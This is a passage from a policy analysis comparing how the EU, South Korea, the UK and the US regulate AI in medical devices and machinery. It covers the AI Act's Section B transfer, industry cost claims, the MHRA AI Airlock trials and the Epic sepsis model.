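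Even a stronger instruction might not be enough for hospitals' duties. The Commission would add the AI requirements to the annex of device law that sets requirements for devices, and a hospital's duty to assign a trained doctor is not a requirement for the device. Legislators would probably have to write such duties into the regulation itself, as the German doctors recommend. Olbrechts, a director of the manufacturers' own association, suggests that the annex should reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk AI. That would transfer more than the Commission proposed, because Section 3 contains the deployers' duties.

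Parliament's March text had a different weakness. According to DIGITALEUROPE, it provided that the rules for each sector "shall not go beyond" the AI Act. Such a clause stops the Commission from setting stricter requirements for a surgical robot than the Act does, but not weaker ones.

Software that sorts emergency patients could remain under the full Act even if it belongs to a product that falls under Section B, unless legislators or a court decide otherwise. Section B only lifts duties from systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, and sorting emergency patients is also on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses in Annex III.

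### How long would the gap last?

The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, warned of a regulatory gap lasting five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE expects the extra delay to be negligible. It argues that longer estimates seem to assume that every sector would need a full legislative procedure, when the Commission could use delegated acts.

The machinery deal supports DIGITALEUROPE's view of what is legally possible. Legislators gave the Commission about two years and set the same starting date as for Section A products. But four months later, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft, and the proposal sets it no deadline for devices. Manufacturers have also asked for time to adjust. BVMed's *Position paper AI Omnibus and MDR revision*, from the German device industry, proposed that any postponement give companies at least 24 months.

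If the transfer happened before August 2028, patients would not lose an existing protection, because the AI Act's duties for devices would not have started. They would lose the assurance that those duties will start on a fixed date. The German Medical Association proposes delaying the transfer until the new device rules apply. Olbrechts shares the concern about a gap but relies on the Commission to act quickly. If manufacturers are right that the transfer can be quick, the doctors' condition would burden them very little.

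### What has Section B produced for cars, aircraft and ships?

These three sectors have been in Section B from the start, and DIGITALEUROPE cites them as proof that the arrangement works. It says no one complains that AI in cars or aircraft is regulated inconsistently with the rest of the Act.

There has been little to complain about so far. The Act's instruction on vehicle rules has applied only since July 2026, and by early December it did not appear to have added any requirements to EU vehicle law. The Commission last changed the rules for driverless vehicles in March, before the instruction applied. In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, began consulting in November 2025 on draft specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI, but these do not appear to have become binding. The AI Act does not appear to have added any requirements to marine equipment law either.

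Marine equipment would be the closest precedent for medical devices, because its makers also use notified bodies. However, DIGITALEUROPE contradicts itself on marine law, presenting it as an example of the EU's common product template in Section B and, two sentences later, listing it among three regimes that do not follow the template.

Vehicle law offers some evidence for the sectoral approach. Vehicle specialists wrote a formula for how a driverless vehicle must respond when another car cuts in, and UN experts have added requirements for a safety case and for monitoring after approval. A general AI law could not have set the formula's braking figures. But vehicle experts developed these rules on their own initiative as part of road safety work, so the rules do not show whether the Commission can carry the AI Act's duties on bias or training data into a sectoral law without weakening them.

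### What would manufacturers save?

The main cost estimate comes from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, which puts the burden of applying both laws at €31 billion over five years, spread over 2.2 million European manufacturers. It also estimates that a company with 50 employees would pay nearly €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards to add an AI safety component. It bases these figures on a method from the study behind the Commission's original impact assessment.

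The €31 billion total averages about €14,000 for each of the 2.2 million manufacturers. At the small company's rates, five years would cost about €1.35 million, so the total would cover only about 23,000 such companies, or 1% of manufacturers. The estimate may therefore be consistent with high costs for a few companies and none for most, but the average does not show what a typical company would pay.

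More importantly, the figure is the cost of compliance, not the saving from a transfer. If every duty remains, as DIGITALEUROPE promises, the company still has to check its training data, keep logs and write its documentation, and would save only the duplicated work. A much larger saving would mean some duties had disappeared. No independent estimate of the saving appears to exist, and BEUC complained in May that legislators were changing the Act's scope without a proper impact assessment.

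DIGITALEUROPE also warns that when the EU last replaced its device rules, certification times doubled to between 12 and 24 months and costs rose by 260%. This is a good reason to avoid badly prepared changes, and it also applies to moving AI duties into product law, because the device reform was itself a rewrite of sectoral law.

### What the forklift driver's colleague gains and loses

The union authors Ståhl and Romani imagined a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. The table shows how three arrangements would protect that worker, assuming the system is high-risk and its model is locked. The middle column shows the law as it has stood since July 2026.

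| | AI Act and machinery law together | Machinery law with AI duties added | Machinery law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images must represent the people near the truck | Yes | Yes, if the Commission follows the Act closely | No specific rule |
| The employer must keep the logs it controls | Yes, for at least six months | No such duty from either law | No |
| The employer must inform workers and assign trained staff to oversee the system | Yes | Only as far as workplace law requires | Only as far as workplace law requires |
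| New trucks of a design already on sale | Exempt until the design changes significantly | Must comply, unless the Commission adds an exemption | No new AI duties |

Whether anyone finds out why the truck did not brake could depend on the rule on logs. The amending law requires the Commission to carry over the maker's duty to keep logs, but that duty covers only logs under the maker's control. In a warehouse, the employer may well hold the logs, and its matching duty is in Article 26, which does not carry over. The truck would have to record the event, but the employer could delete the record within weeks without breaking either the AI Act or machinery law.

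The worker benefits from the last row because, under current machinery law, a maker can't avoid the new requirements by launching its forklift just before they start and then leaving the design unchanged.

Machinery law's narrower test for a substantial modification makes it easier to release an updated detection model without a new assessment. This could help the worker if the new model is better, or harm them if it recognises fewer people in dark clothing. Legislators could give the worker the benefits of both laws by adding the employer's duties to machinery law or workplace law, but the July amendment does not require anyone to do so.

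## How do South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States divide the work?

EU legislators are still debating whether device makers should comply with one law or two, but other countries have already chosen. South Korea passed a general AI law but lets device makers meet many of its requirements by following sectoral law. The United Kingdom relies on sectoral law alone. In the United States, federal agencies regulate products, and Colorado's general AI law leaves medical devices to them.

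### South Korea: following device law counts

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with the presidential decree that fills in its details. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three sets of duties. Generative and high-impact AI must meet transparency rules, the most powerful models must meet safety rules, and high-impact systems also have wider governance duties.

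*High-impact AI* is South Korea's counterpart to the EU's high-risk class. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes it as AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in critical fields such as healthcare, energy and education. The Korean definition therefore depends on the field and the possible harm, not on whether sectoral law requires outside assessment.

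South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company with a high-impact system to manage the system's risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise it and keep records. For tumour-marking software, much of this would repeat medical device law. The government consulted the ministries and agencies responsible for medical products, finance, nuclear safety, trade and personal data, and then addressed the overlap in the Act's decree. A company that fulfils its duties under a relevant sectoral law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, counts as having fulfilled its duties under the AI Basic Act.

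The shortcut does not work in reverse. A maker that follows the AI Basic Act must still comply with device law, because existing laws continue to apply to AI, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains.

This is close to what European device manufacturers want, because the maker prepares one set of evidence for one regulator. The risk is that a general duty has no practical effect wherever the sectoral law is weaker. For example, if device law requires less explanation of a result than the AI Basic Act does, a maker who follows device law may never have to provide the additional explanation. The EU's planned delegated acts can limit AI Act duties only if overall protection does not fall.

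Hospitals have few duties under the Korean law. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, which is critical of the draft, a hospital using AI for diagnosis counts only as a "user". It does not have to explain how it uses the AI, whereas the EU's AI Act gives deployers several duties.

Enforcement of South Korea's AI law has barely started. The government can fine a company after an investigation and a corrective order, but it has promised not to do so for at least the first year, and it appears to have imposed no fines by early December 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft decree had delayed the law's consequences and narrowed its reach so far that regulation became largely symbolic. That criticism matters more for software that ranks job applicants than for medical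 devices, because the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety still enforces device law, while applicant-ranking software has no comparable safety regulator.

### The United Kingdom: device law without an AI law

The UK has no general AI statute. In 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026. The promised legislation would have covered models, not the products that contain them.

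The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. *Approved bodies*, the British counterparts of notified bodies, assess higher-risk devices, while makers of most Class I devices declare compliance themselves and register the product.

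The old rules require reassessment after a substantial change, but the guidance on what counts as substantial is fragmented, dated and hard to apply consistently, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Many manufacturers look to newer EU guidance instead, even though the older guidance is the relevant one in Great Britain. Recent amendments strengthened the duty to monitor devices after sale, but the MHRA concedes that these rules assume a change in performance will be discrete and detectable.

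### What did the AI Airlock trials find?

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox that the MHRA opened in April 2024 to find out where device law fits AI badly. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products chosen from 51 applications. Three were tested in more than one environment, and experts examined the other four only in simulation workshops. The companies gathered their own evidence, so the results are more useful as examples of problems than as measurements of them.

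The makers of TORTUS, which drafts doctors' notes from consultations, tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. A filter that removes invented content worked in both. A guardrail against users who try to manipulate the model worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because the doctors were not trying to manipulate it. A company could therefore pass a demanding test that has little to do with how people use its product.

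The trial also tested whether notes went beyond the product's purpose, such as by influencing a diagnosis. The MHRA reports possible signs of this in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. It does not explain how this improvement fits with the guardrail that made no significant difference.

These figures matter because British device law does not cover some of the AI tools that clinicians use. Under MHRA guidance reported in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A language model can produce a diagnosis in a summary even if its maker never intended it to, so the product may function as a medical device without having been assessed as one.

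Another trial dealt with changes to a supplier's model, which ordinary change plans handle badly. It involved NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which writes summaries when patients leave hospital. The trial plan covered changes to the prompts, the reference data, the monitoring and the underlying language model. A new version had to pass checks before release, such as those for invented content and completeness, and was tracked on the same measures afterwards. Switching to another model in the same family might count as a minor change, and switching to one that reasons differently as a major one. The trial also found that having one language model grade another's work was not enough on its own.

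The risk to patients can rise even when the software stays the same. DeepX AI, which helps to sort skin lesions that may be cancerous, explored whether a plan could gradually reduce how often a clinician confirms its results. Checks can also weaken without a plan. TORTUS reached a precision of 98.9% in real use, and workshop participants warned that doctors may check such a reliable tool less carefully over time. The MHRA suggests that makers could watch for this by tracking, for example, how long doctors spend on a review and how much they edit.

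The maker of PANProfiler Colorectal, software that analyses tissue slides, compared versions 1.0 and 1.1. The update improved performance without changing the software's purpose or risk class, but current guidance did not make clear whether the change was significant. Octopath, which also reads tissue slides, found about 91% of cases, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed. A maker could therefore confuse one bad week with lasting drift.

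While the MHRA was preparing its report, the government published draft regulations that provide for change control plans like those in the United States. An approved body would have to approve a plan before the maker could use it, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The draft does not extend the plans to Class I devices or general laboratory tests, so PANProfiler could not use one. Makers of Class I software also don't need an approved body's permission for updates, so the products that get the least outside review would have no agreed plan for testing new versions.

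### What did the national commission recommend?

The MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. According to the government announcement *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. The most novel recommendation is staged authorisation, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the model would gain fuller authorisation only after performing well with real patients.

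The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a public search tool for safety information, and fines for makers who break the rules. It found that makers self-declare many AI products as Class I, so little is known about their risks and benefits, and that some may need more oversight before use. HTN quotes the commission as saying that, for products that adapt, identifying and checking changes before sale will become "more difficult and impractical" under the current framework.

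Staged authorisation could produce evidence that tests before sale cannot, but the first patients would bear more of the uncertainty. The approach also depends on hospitals having staff to supervise. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI safely.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them did not change the law. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that a third phase of the AI Airlock will focus on monitoring and managing devices after sale.

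The Health Bill may bring a larger change. In September the government proposed powers to create a system in which the MHRA would license devices sold through the domestic route itself, instead of relying on approved bodies (*MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled in Government's Health Bill*). That would bring Great Britain closer to the American model and end the arrangement in which makers choose and pay their assessor. The MHRA would need many more specialists, and ministers would still have to consult on the details before licensing could begin.

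### The United States: Colorado makes room for the FDA

American states can add general AI laws to the federal rules for each product. In 2024, Colorado passed the first such law billed as comprehensive. The state delayed it until June 2026, and its attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

The governor had already signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and healthcare. The new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Developers must instead tell their customers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. The law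 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's replacement law has exceptions for medical devices under FDA oversight, and for organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and companies that handle patient data for them (Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026)). The device exception avoids double regulation. The HIPAA exception is broader, because HIPAA covers nearly all hospitals, including those that use software the FDA has never examined.

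California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, not products.

### How did the Epic sepsis model avoid FDA review?

A sectoral regime protects people only from products that its laws cover. In December 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must advise health professionals without analysing medical images or signals. It must also let them review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on that advice.

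Epic's sepsis model calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record. Hundreds of US hospitals used it without FDA review, even though a nurse who sees a rising score may have little way to check how the model calculated it.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied the model to the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures.

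At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics. An alert can help these patients most, but they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

The study covered only one hospital and the first version of the model. FDA review would have required someone outside Epic to look at the evidence before hospitals relied on the model. It still might not have exposed the weakness, since the agency has cleared many AI devices on limited clinical evidence.

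FDA guidance from 2022 classed software that warns of sepsis as a medical device, because staff have too little time to review the reasons for an urgent alarm. The agency loosened its policy in January 2026 and now tolerates, for example, some software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it still appears to treat urgent sepsis alarms as devices. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA does not appear to have publicly required Epic to seek authorisation. It did authorise a different AI tool for sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, so products with much the same purpose have reached hospitals both with and without FDA review.

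### One hospital tool in three countries

Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses which patients may be developing sepsis. The company retrains the model on recent records every quarter, so after a year its customers are using the fifth version.

| | South Korea | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Device law, which also counts towards the AI Basic Act | Device law | Device law, if the software is a device |
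| Outside check before sale | Under device law | By an approved body, or none in Class I | By the FDA, or none if the software is not a device |
| Each retrained version | Device law decides; the AI Basic Act requires no separate approval | An approved body may have to assess it; draft rules would allow a plan | Needs no new application if it follows an approved plan |
| Hospital's duties under a general AI law | Apparently none, as a "user" | No such law | Probably none in Colorado |

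In Great Britain, the product's class depends largely on whether the software allows "direct diagnosis", which generally puts it above Class I. The AI Airlock found persistent uncertainty about what that phrase means for AI that writes in ordinary language. If the company can argue that its tool only supports a nurse's judgement, it might declare the product Class I and release all five versions without an outside check, though it would still have to monitor them.

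An American company has a similar incentive to argue that its tool is not a device. If the FDA disagrees, the company can still put the quarterly retraining in a change control plan. If the argument succeeds, the company can retrain as often as it likes without showing the FDA anything, and Colorado's exceptions probably cover both the hospital and the company that handles its records.

South Korea's AI Basic Act could matter most for software that falls outside medical device law. If the software is still high-impact because of its role in healthcare, the company cannot use compliance with device law to satisfy the Act, so the Act's duties on risk, explanation and human supervision would apply directly. For now, the company would risk a corrective order but probably not a fine.
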